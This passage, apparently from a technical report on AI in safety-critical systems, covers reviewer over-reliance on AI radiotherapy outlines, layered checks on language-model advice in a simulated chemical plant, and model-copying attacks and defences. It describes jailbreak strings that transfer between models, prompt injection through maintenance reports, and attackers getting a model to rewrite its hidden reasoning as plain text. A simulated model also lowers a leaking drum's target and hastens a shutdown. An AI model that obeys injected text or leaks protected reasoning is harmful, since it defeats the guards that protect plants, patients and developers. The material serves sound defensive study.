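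On average, about 70 per cent of the error remained after physicians corrected an outline, so one that started 10 mm off would still be about 7 mm off. The most effective physician left 43 per cent of the error, and the least effective removed essentially none. Physicians with more than two years of experience did only somewhat better than the rest. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that had been worse before correction was still worse afterwards.

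Adding more reviewers hardly helped. When Guberina and colleagues combined all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline, about 62 per cent of the error remained. The physicians worked separately, but they all started from the same wrong outline, which gave their errors a common cause.

The study was limited to one hospital and concentrated on places where the algorithms disagreed most. The errors came from transferring the target using AI outlines of the bladder and rectum as a guide, not from an AI drawing the target directly. No physician drew the target from scratch, so we can't tell how accurate unaided work would have been. But the same physicians usually finished closer to the right boundary when they began with a better outline, which is strong evidence that the starting point affected their judgement.

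Arjmandi and colleagues found that when the two oncologists edited AI outlines of the prostate, their agreement with each other rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But for the prostate and rectum, the edited outlines were generally no closer to a consensus drawn by three specialists than the manual ones were. A clinic that judged the AI by how well its doctors agreed would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

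This tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection.

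Reviewers can also miss errors that are easy to see. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, asked four physicists to approve outlines in an earlier version of the Radiation Planning Assistant. The first physicist caught one of two planted errors before a software bug stopped the test. The test was restarted with fewer cases, and none of the physicists noticed that ten slices had been deleted from a target outline, even though the program warned of large edits. The test was very small, and the physicists weren't used to being responsible for outlines. Nealon and colleagues sensibly did not count this step as a safety check.

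People catch errors more reliably when they have a record to compare with. In the study by Court and colleagues, five physicists caught 80 per cent of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms, because they could compare each plan with the prescribed dose. Wrong margins were much harder to judge. Two physicists didn't check margins and missed every margin error. The other three caught them all, but also flagged 37, 69 and 87 per cent of the correct cases. Clinic staff would soon learn to ignore such warnings. A reviewer checking an AI outline has even less to go on, because no written rule gives the boundary.

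A doctor who outlined the target before seeing the AI's version would provide a more independent check. But this would take as long as manual outlining, so the clinic would not save the time it had hoped to.

### Partial remedies

To prevent some errors before review, the developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant are adding default margins for each institution and an alert when a user changes them. A checklist can help reviewers find the errors that remain. The one tested in *Development and validation of a checklist* improved error detection, and a much shorter version worked about as well.

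Software can also look for suspicious outlines, though its detection and false-alarm rates seem far less well established than those of the dose checks. The simplest method is to check whether an outline is anatomically plausible. A few lines of code could find an outline that skips ten slices, the error that the physicists missed. Other rules could flag a bladder of impossible size or a kidney on the wrong side. But such rules could miss a target outlined 7 mm too far forward, because its size and shape can still be plausible.

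A second outlining model could flag places where its outline differs from the first model's. Guberina and colleagues found their test cases in a similar way, by looking for large differences between two algorithms. However, this method can't find errors that both algorithms share, and such errors are likely when a boundary is hard to see.

Small differences between programs can also cause false alarms. Court and colleagues added a reference outline with a 5 mm margin, drawn by separate software, to help the physicists spot wrong margins, but it didn't reduce their false alarms. Some physicists had also recreated the margins themselves and flagged correct plans because the programs differed slightly.

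Even a fairly accurate second model would produce many false alarms, because serious errors are uncommon. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the outlines that need major edits and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. At the English rate of 3.5 per cent, 1,000 sets of outlines would include 35 that need major edits. The model would catch 28 of these and wrongly flag about 97 others, so more than three in four warnings would be false. The check may still be worthwhile if each false warning takes only a minute to dismiss.

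An uncertainty map colours the parts of an outline where the AI's estimated uncertainty is highest, so that the reviewer can concentrate on them. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* suggests showing uncertainty as one way to reduce automation bias. But a network can assign low uncertainty to a part it has outlined wrongly, and a reviewer may then pay less attention to the part that needs correcting.

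Monitoring matters because the software keeps changing. One English department reported using three different AI tools in three consecutive years, and some departments had to switch tools when a supplier left the market. Only two of the departments reported an audit after adopting AI. A clinic could keep a set of old scans with agreed outlines and run every new version on them before use. It could also track how often staff make major edits. If the rate doubled from 3.5 to 7 per cent, the clinic would expect 14 major edits in 200 patients instead of 7, enough to justify an investigation. A falling rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking closely.

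Finally, a clinic can use wider margins so that the target still gets enough radiation when its outline is somewhat wrong. Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to the small volumes that the worse algorithm had left out and the physicians had not added back in their corrections. With a 3 mm margin, 23 per cent of these volumes received too little radiation, compared with 15 per cent at 5 mm and 8 per cent at 7 mm. Wider margins protect against undetected errors but expose more healthy tissue to radiation, which adaptive treatment is meant to avoid.

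## Language models in industrial plants: operating advice and controller code

A chemical plant has written rules for almost everything, such as the range of each setting, the steps of each procedure and the pressure at which the plant must shut down. But plants depend on human operators when a fault falls outside what the automatic controls were designed for (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*). A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, could read the alarms and procedures and advise these operators. It could also write the programs that control the pumps and valves.

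### From free text to a proposal

Suppose a drum of liquid is leaking and a language model writes, "The drum is losing liquid, so bring its target level down a little." A conventional program can't check this advice against the plant's rules, because the sentence contains no controller name and no number.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, therefore test a structured record instead. ADMITBench is a framework from the company Refiant and Imperial College London for deciding whether a plant could accept a language model's proposal. For the leaking drum, the record might look like this:

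| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Set the drum's target level to 20 kmol |
| Diagnosis | Leak in the drum |
| Evidence | Latest level reading, with its source |
| Checks performed | Level controller is in automatic mode; level reading verified |
| Authority | May propose limited changes for a person to approve |
| Confidence | 80 per cent |
| Way back | Restore the previous target |

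A kilomole (kmol) is a measure of quantity, about 58 kg for acetone. The record also holds the information an auditor would need to trace the decision.

The plant sets the model's authority level in advance. At the lowest level, the model may only explain, recommend checks or suggest calling someone more senior. At the middle level, it may propose limited changes for a person to approve. At the highest level, it may propose actions from a fixed list, within fixed limits. The level can drop during an emergency, but model output requesting more authority can't raise it.

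The format requires the model to give a definite answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. The model might write a sensible explanation for raising the level and then enter a lower number. The plant would act on the number, so the tests have to use it too.

### Seven tests in a fixed order

Each record goes through seven tests, T0 to T6:

| Test | Requirement | How the program decides |
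|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and refers only to things that exist in the plant | Compares fields and names |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state | Looks up the cited readings |
| T2 | The record addresses the hazard that matters, or passes the decision to someone else | Compares it with the hazards that engineers have listed |
| T3 | The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure | Looks up permissions and required steps |
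| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable | Runs a simulation or applies fixed rules |
| T5 | The action is useful compared with other acceptable ones | Calculates a score |
| T6 | A reviewer can reconstruct the decision | Keeps an audit trail |

A record that fails any test from T0 to T4 is out, however good the rest of it is. A record that passes them all gets an overall score:

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

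Each s is the score between 0 and 1 for the test with that number. A proposal that scores 1 for evidence and hazard, 0.9 for procedure, 0.5 for consequences and 0.8 for usefulness gets 0.79. A rejected record gets no score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a missing permission. Proposals to wait, verify a reading or hand the decision to a person can also pass, and sometimes they are the only ones that should.

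No language model judges T0 to T4, and the same record, rules and simulator always give the same result. T0 checks only form, and T4 is usually a numerical calculation. T1, T2 and T3 also apply fixed rules, but those rules encode judgements engineers made beforehand about meaning, such as which readings are enough to justify opening a vent. T2 is the furthest from an ordinary calculation. A program can confirm that the record names low drum level as the hazard, but not that the model has understood why the level is falling. T3 has a similar weakness, because the record can list a step that nobody carried out.

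Misra and colleagues warn that an incomplete procedure or a wrong limit in the plant's files can produce misleading results. They supply files for two small process units, a reactor and a distillation column, and plan to publish model results later. The first results for the method come from a larger simulated plant.

### One proposal for a leaking drum

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. At the top of its distillation column, vapour condenses and collects in a drum. Some of the liquid returns to the column and the rest leaves as product. The plant shuts down if the drum holds less than 10.59 kmol.

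In one scenario, the drum leaks 100 kmol an hour, while 73.2 kmol an hour normally leaves as product. As the level falls below its target, the level controller cuts the product flow, and once that flow stops, the drum loses only a net 26.8 kmol an hour. But if someone lowers the target, the controller keeps sending product out and the drum loses a net amount of nearly 100 kmol an hour. Starting from 30 kmol, it would reach the shutdown limit in about 12 minutes instead of 43.

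A language model running without the tests did lower the target. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nobody intervened. A carefully completed record for this action could get through most of the tests:

1. The new target of 20 kmol is within the permitted range of 16 to 40, and the record is complete. It passes T0.
2. The level reading is in the plant's trusted log, so it passes T1.
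3. The record names low drum level as the hazard, which is correct. It passes T2.
4. The rules allow changes of target during a fault, and the record lists the required steps. It passes T3.
5. The simulator runs 30 minutes ahead with the leak still open. The drum reaches the shutdown limit, so the proposal fails T4.

The diagnosis was right and the action was permitted, but the action made the fault worse. A simulation covering only the next ten minutes would probably have missed this. Misra and colleagues therefore take the simulation length from the plant's files, and the model can't shorten it.

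The version of T4 that Vyas and Mercangöz used also rejects a proposal that stays within the limits but reduces the safety margin too much compared with doing nothing. In a drum that normally holds 30 kmol, the permitted reduction is about 4 kmol.

T4 can also be too strict, because it rejects any proposal that ends at a shutdown limit within the 30 minutes, even if doing nothing would get there sooner. It would reject an action that postponed the shutdown by 15 minutes, although the delay might give someone time to close a valve. Vyas and Mercangöz also tried using the simulator to compare proposals, so that the one that delays a shutdown the longest can then be chosen. For the leaking drum, this method selected a proposal to feed less material into the plant and raise the temperature target at the top of the column. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, and the plant kept running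 until the leak ended.

### Results on the simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as failed pumps, stuck valves and a biased pressure sensor. Without intervention, 18 ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops for each of four language models under five ways of checking its proposals.

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
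|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulator chooses the best proposal | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| T0 to T3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| T0 to T4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For the first three models, most of the improvement came from adding the model itself, which often only had to detect a failed pump and start the spare. The checks made little further difference. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a gap of one or two stops is weak evidence of a real difference.

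Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the three open models, improved much more with tests T0 to T3. When a single pump failed, it did nothing without the tests, but with them it started the spare within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the record and getting specific error messages guided the model towards a useful command. If so, part of the benefit came from this guidance rather than from blocking bad actions, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

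The checks mattered more in another set of runs, where GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes until the fault ended, which gave it more chances to do damage. The plant stopped nine times without a check on consequences or procedure, five times with T0 to T3, and six times with T0 to T4. In one run, the model kept changing the feed rate and pressure target to deal with a faulty vent. After the vent fault ended, the drum ran low and the plant stopped.

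No check could have kept the plant within its limits in every scenario. In four of them, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions tested would have done so. The right response in those four was to call for help or shut down in a controlled way.

The tests also missed some bad proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz submitted 20 prepared proposals that broke the rules, and the tests blocked 12. These included four attempts to bypass a safety function and six requests for emergency venting or cooling without the required evidence. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that this isn't an estimate of how well the tests would perform on arbitrary proposals.

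Time is a bigger problem than the table suggests, because the simulated plant was paused while the models and checks ran. The plant stops 6.9 minutes after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails. Detecting such a failure took about two minutes in a separate test, which would leave about five minutes to respond. Qwen3 8B with T0 to T4 averaged 6.6 minutes per decision on the researchers' hardware, so its answer would have come too late. GPT-5 nano with T0 to T3 took 28 seconds. The design in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) limits the time spent searching for an acceptable plan, after which a separate safety system takes over.

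T4's simulator was also an exact copy of the plant and had access to the plant's true state. A real simulator would have errors, which would weaken T4 just as they weaken the monitor in the Simplex design.

All four models are small, and stronger ones would probably have avoided some of the stops. But stronger models can also give advice that doesn't fit the situation. *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether models can recommend maintenance based on engineers' rules about sensor readings. When the researchers inverted the condition in a rule, leading models still chose the original answer 49 to 63 per cent of the time. Such advice would look reasonable to anyone who didn't check it against the reading.

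### Writing controller code in a loop

Engineers can check a language model's work more thoroughly when the model writes a program before the plant runs than when it gives advice during a fault. Many plants run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read the sensors, run a program and set the outputs many times a second. *From Detection to Action* describes an earlier assistant that writes fragments of these programs on request.

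The finished program contains no AI. Engineers can read it, test it and prove properties of it, usually without the time pressure of an emergency.

A large industrial mixer with a door provides a simple example. One requirement is that the motor must never run while the door is open. In formal notation, this becomes

G ¬(door_open ∧ motor_on)

G means "at the end of every cycle", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The development loop then works as follows:

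1. An engineer writes down the requirements and their formal versions.
2. The language model writes the program.
3. A compiler translates the program for the controller. If it finds an error, such as an undefined variable, it returns a message and the model tries again.
4. A model checker examines every state that the program can reach, for every possible sequence of inputs. The "model" here is a mathematical description of the program and has nothing to do with the language model.
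5. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence of inputs that leads to it, called a counterexample. The language model uses this to correct the program, and the loop starts again at the compiler.

For the mixer, the counterexample might be a case where an operator opens the door and presses the start button in the same cycle. The program turns the motor off because the door is open, then turns it back on because the button is pressed. Testers could easily miss this combination, but the checker will find it if it runs to completion.

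A program with 20 yes-or-no variables has at most 2²⁰ states, about a million, and a computer can check them one at a time. With 100 variables there can be up to about 10³⁰, so the checker has to handle large groups of states together. It may run out of time or memory before it proves the property or finds a violation. Short programs with few timers and counters are much easier to check.

### Programs that pass and are still dangerous

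The model checker supports only one of the claims that Bloomfield and Rushby require for software, that the program meets its specification. It can't show that the specification is right. All four of these mixer programs could pass:

| Gap in the specification | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Nobody wrote a rule about restarting | The motor starts by itself as soon as the door closes, perhaps with a cleaner inside |
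| "Stop when the door opens" became "stop at some point after the door opens" | The motor runs for another minute with the door open |
| No rule requires the mixer to work | The motor never starts |
| The proof assumes that the door switch is always right | The motor runs with the door open because the switch has stuck |

The second program passes only if the mistranslated rule replaced the stricter formula above. The third is safe but useless, which is why engineers also need to specify what the machine must do.

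Using the language model to translate the requirements into formulas saves work, but it can turn a misunderstanding into a common-cause failure. If the model misinterprets the requirements as allowing the motor a minute to stop, it can write a program and a formula that both allow a minute, and the checker will confirm that they agree. An engineer should at least review the formulas, which are much shorter than the program. It also helps to prepare a few deliberately faulty programs and confirm that the checker rejects them.

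The loop can also make a weak specification more harmful. Suppose that half of the model's programs are correct, 45 per cent have errors that the checker catches, and 5 per cent have errors that no formula covers. With a single attempt per task, 5 per cent of tasks would send a faulty program to the plant. If the model instead retries until a program passes, every task eventually succeeds, but about 9 per cent (5 of every 55 passing programs) send a faulty one. The share rises because each retry is another chance to produce an error that the checker can't detect. A success rate for such a loop therefore means little without a separate count of the faults left in the programs that passed.

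This is still a large improvement on always using the first program, which would be wrong half the time. Engineers can address the remaining errors by adding requirements, each of which will apply to all later programs.

### A second language model as the guard

A second language model can review the first model's output for problems that no formula covers. It might flag that a mixer shouldn't restart by itself, or that lowering the target level of a leaking drum makes no sense. It needs no simulator or formal rules, and it can use the same procedures and alarms as the first model.

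Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a rule-based alternative, object that a second model used to check the first may make the same mistake, because it often shares the first model's training background and therefore its blind spots. They would use language models to help people state their intentions and review evidence, but never to automate a consequential safety decision.

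Some evidence from the simulated plant suggests that different models can make the same mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini extra information about the controllers and the amount of liquid in the drum. In several trials, both still proposed sending more liquid from the drum to the column while the drum was draining. The two models come from the same family, so this shows little about whether models from different companies would share mistakes.

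If a reviewing model shares the first model's misunderstanding, it is less likely to catch the resulting mistakes, just as a second perception system is less useful in scenes that are hard for both systems. The reviewer's average performance on unrelated errors would not reveal this weakness. To measure it, developers would have to give both models the same cases and count how often the reviewer approves the first model's actual mistakes.

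Bloomfield and Rushby answer the objection well. They accept guards that themselves contain AI, as long as simpler guards stand behind them and the last ones are conventional. An imperfect reviewer that stops half of the bad proposals halves the number that reach the next layer, and the final safety argument doesn't depend on that reviewer.

A reviewer helps only if it reduces how often the plant needs its shutdown system, and in the simulated plant it sometimes did the opposite. Adding a reviewer raised the number of plant stops from 13 to 15 with Llama 3.2 3B, and from 9 to 11 with GPT-5 nano intervening every five minutes. The reviewer approved some harmful actions and rejected some that could have saved the plant. Rejecting a good proposal during a fault lets the fault get worse, so an overly cautious reviewer can be worse than none. Developers should therefore judge a reviewer by how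 often the plant ends up needing its shutdown system rather than by how many bad proposals it stops.

### Official advice and the shutdown system

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary joint guidance from nine cyber security and intelligence agencies in seven countries. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It warns that language models can invent plausible but false information and concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

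The agencies accept some uses of AI in plants. They describe predictive models used to detect early signs of equipment failure, and expect language models to be used mostly in business networks, on data exported from the plant. They advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, and to keep a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control.

A language model that changes a target level by itself exercises active control, so the guidance would normally call for a person to approve the change. This applies even if the model isn't clearly making a "safety decision" because a separate system handles emergencies. The plant stops less than seven minutes after a pump failure, so that person has little time to think and may simply accept the suggestion, as over-reliant reviewers do elsewhere. For a simple action such as starting a spare pump, a conventional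 rule would be faster and easier to verify than the model, with or without human approval.

The language model must have no control over the plant's shutdown system because the rest of the safety argument depends on that system. Suppose the shutdown system fails in one of 1,000 emergencies. If the model could switch it off, and wrongly did so in one of 100, the chance of failure would rise about elevenfold, from 0.001 to about 0.011. Engineers would also have to include the model's behaviour in their evidence that the shutdown system is reliable.

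An attacker could make this much worse by hiding instructions in text that the model reads, such as a maintenance report. CISA lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the risks. A model misled in this way can still propose a harmful setting, but it can't disable the shutdown system if no connection allows it to.

In the simulated plant, Vyas and Mercangöz let the model request new targets or start spare pumps, but the shutdown system's 11 protective functions can override the resulting commands, and six of them also stop the plant. The model can't bypass these functions or change their limits. The functions also don't use the ordinary controllers' readings. In one scenario, the controllers' pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, but the protective functions still respond to the true pressure.

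A real plant needs a separate sensor, wiring and power supply to measure the true pressure, which a simulator can supply directly. The equipment that carries out the shutdown can also fail. In another scenario, the protective system signals a hydrogen vent to open fully, but the damaged valve reaches only 20 per cent of its normal opening. The simulated plant has a second, independent valve for this case, and a relief valve as a further backup.

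## Copying a model through its answers, and how to limit it

Each answer an AI component gives reveals something about the parameters that produced it. Someone who collects enough answers may be able to work out those parameters, or train another model to behave in much the same way, without breaking into the computer that runs the component. Engineers call both of these extraction.

### How a copy makes the original easier to fool

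Suppose an attacker wants a car's perception network to miss a pedestrian, and one in 100,000 small changes to an image has this effect. At one try per second on the real system, the search takes about 28 hours and leaves 100,000 altered images in the logs. With a copy of the network, the attacker can search on a private computer and show the car only the image that worked, so the confidentiality failure leads to an integrity failure.

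Attacking a model through a copy works only if inputs that fool the copy also fool the original. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained a substitute for a commercial classifier of handwritten digits, using only the labels the classifier returned. When they altered images to fool the substitute, the original misclassified 84 per cent of them.

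Attackers have less control over which mistake the original makes. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017) that images designed to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced that label on a different model. This does little to make a self-driving car safer, since labelling a pedestrian as anything else may be dangerous.

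The rate at which attacks carry over from one language model to another varies widely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of text that make a model answer requests it should refuse. The strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66 per cent of cases but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only 2 per cent. They worked especially well on OpenAI's models, perhaps because one of the open models had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. That would fit the idea that copying a model makes it easier to carry attacks over to it, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect. All these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

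How much a copy helps an attacker depends on the guard. The monitor in a Simplex design is built for a learned controller that may give any command, so an attacker gains nothing by finding the worst one. A copy is much more useful against a system whose guard relies on the AI's own perception.

### Recovering the exact parameters

The simplest model to copy is a linear one, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

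y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

It has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 suitable exact answers determine it. With two inputs, an attacker needs three:

1. The inputs (0, 0) give 2, so b = 2.
2. The inputs (1, 0) give 5, so w₁ = 3.
3. The inputs (0, 1) give 6, so w₂ = 4.

The attacker can now predict every other answer. Inputs are "suitable" if no answer follows from the others. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are unsuitable because the third answer follows from the first two, so they would reveal the sum of the two weights but not each weight.

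Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used the same idea on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They needed 650 queries to copy a simple digit classifier hosted by Amazon.

Neural networks are harder to copy. Many, including those for ACAS Xu, are piecewise linear, so the attacker has to find the inputs at which individual neurons switch on or off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack that did this for a network with 100,000 parameters. It took about 3 million queries, and the copy's outputs matched the original's to within about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The attack requires very precise answers and a free choice of inputs, and it gets harder as layers are added.

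Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of some commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The last layer of such a model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or part of a word that could come next. The tens of thousands of scores all depend on this one short list. The researchers found the length of the list by collecting many sets of scores and counting how many were independent.

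| Target | What the researchers recovered | Queries or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon digit classifier (2016) | Whole model | 650 queries |
| Network with 100,000 parameters (2020) | Whole model | About 3 million queries |
| OpenAI's ada and babbage (2024) | Last layer | Under $20 |
| OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo (2024) | Length of the internal list | Estimated at under $2,000 for the whole last layer |

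OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The last layer is a small part of a language model, and the large copying campaigns reported in 2026 didn't attempt exact recovery.

### Imitating a commercial model

Those campaigns used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends many questions, collects the answers and trains a new model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for copying without permission.

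Unlike an exact copy, which makes the same mistakes as the original, an imitation is reliable only for questions like those it was trained on. The US president's science adviser said in April 2026 that imitations lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). An imitation may also lack the original's safeguards, such as refusing to help with cyberattacks.

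Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes them to three Chinese AI companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding and computer vision |
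| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |

A single request often looked harmless. One typical prompt asked for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded by improving detection, tightening checks on the types of account most often abused, and warning other AI developers and cloud providers.

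This didn't end the copying. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges, between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, about nine times the February total.

The scale is well documented, but outsiders can't easily check who was responsible. Anthropic cites network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but has not published the underlying records. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against all four companies and two others in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

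### Controlling who can ask, and how often

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) warned in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that an adaptive attacker might get round any single AI-specific defence published by then. They wrote mainly about attacks that cause wrong outputs, but the evidence on model copying supports the same conclusion.

The most effective defence is to have no public interface. A model that controls a chemical reactor does not need to accept queries from the internet, and a remote attacker who cannot query it cannot copy it through its answers. However, anyone who buys a product containing the model can feed it inputs and record its outputs. If an infusion pump's AI were a linear model with 20 inputs and gave one answer a minute, the pump's owner could copy it in 21 minutes. At that rate, collecting 3 million answers to copy a neural network would take nearly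 six years with one pump, but less with several.

Authentication, or checking who is asking, keeps out casual copiers and lets providers ban the others. It fails when copiers buy access from someone who has passed the checks. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers do. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. OpenAI now requires resellers to get approval first, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

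Query limits slow down a single account. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need more than eight years to send 3 million queries, but 3,500 accounts could send them in less than a day. The accounts in the February case averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole campaign, so a daily limit of 1,000 might not have affected most of them.

OpenAI had a more extreme case in July 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days. That is an average of four prompts per user, too few for any practical limit on individual users to have stopped this.

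### Hiding part of the answer

Rounding a model's numerical outputs or returning only a label reduces how much each answer reveals. If an attacker wants to learn a linear model's 21 unknown parameters to 16 bits each, 21 exact numerical answers may be enough. But if the model answers only yes or no, each answer gives at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 21 × 16 = 336 answers.

Rounding gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the linear model rounds its answers to the nearest whole number. Changing an input from 0 to 1 gives a poor estimate of its weight, but if the model accepts an input of 100, changing it from 0 to 100 gives the weight to within 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues also copied models that returned only labels.

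With language models, developers mainly hide the reasoning, the text that a model writes while working towards its answer. Users see only a summary. Two companies have measured how much this helps by training one copy on full reasoning and another on summaries:

| Test | Copy trained on full reasoning | Copy trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (Anthropic) | 80.4% | 71.8% |
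| ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws (OpenAI) | 36.0% | 26.2% |
| SEC-bench Pro, a security test (OpenAI) | 38.4% | 30.6% |

The Anthropic figures come from 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, and the OpenAI figures from 日本時事新聞. The copies trained on summaries were worse, but still useful. OpenAI's scores are for copies that could reason at great length. When OpenAI limited them to much shorter reasoning, the copy trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, at 18.0 per cent to 13.6 per cent.

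Hiding the reasoning also fails if an attacker can get the model to repeat it. In the July campaign, attackers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to write it out as plain text in another. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the model could read the encrypted reasoning.

OpenAI has since tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. It also trains its models to refuse such requests, and uses separate classifiers to check requests and outputs. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, the company tested these defences with AI attackers that changed their approach as they went:

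| Reasoning the attacker wants | Success against GPT-6 Astra at release | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker would now choose the second route, so the best success rate has fallen 60-fold, from 54 to 0.9 per cent. Each failed attempt also gives OpenAI another chance to notice the attacker. But these figures are averages over six AI attackers, and a real attacker would use whichever worked best.

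Anthropic has made similar changes. Early evidence suggests that these changes have reduced the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). If 16 million attempts had previously yielded 16 million pieces of reasoning, the same number of attempts would now yield between 160,000 and 1.6 million.

### Detecting copiers by their behaviour

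Developers can detect a copying campaign even when each request looks normal. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. Developers should also share their findings with each other, since copiers spread their requests over several companies and cloud services.

Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after they began copying, 许 reports. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week. But OpenAI took until July 28 to stop the campaign that began on July 1, and by then the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

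Copying is hard to detect mainly because honest customers send similar requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every copying method it lists also has harmless uses, such as asking a model to explain how it graded an answer. Resellers make detection harder by mixing copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, but that could still be hundreds in every million. OpenAI's report gives no such figure.

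Companies also have a financial reason to do little about copying, because copiers pay for their queries. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning them away. Copiers can move to a company with weaker defences, so one developer's success may have a limited effect on the total amount of copying.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's outputs that a copy trained on them also learns. It can provide evidence of copying afterwards, but it doesn't prevent copying.

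For classifiers, developers can watermark the model by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) could identify a copy with 95 per cent confidence using fewer than 100 queries. The watermark reduced the original model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

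A model can watermark its text by slightly favouring certain words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the watermark can be detected in a copy even if only 5 per cent of the copy's training text had it. This result requires access to the copy's parameters. A copier can also weaken the watermark by having another model reword the text before training on it.

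The first kind of watermark is poorly suited to a safety-critical component because the unusual answers are deliberate errors. An attacker who discovers the secret inputs can use them to cause an integrity failure. Developers would have to show that these inputs can't occur in service or that a guard will catch the resulting outputs.

### When the defences weaken a guard

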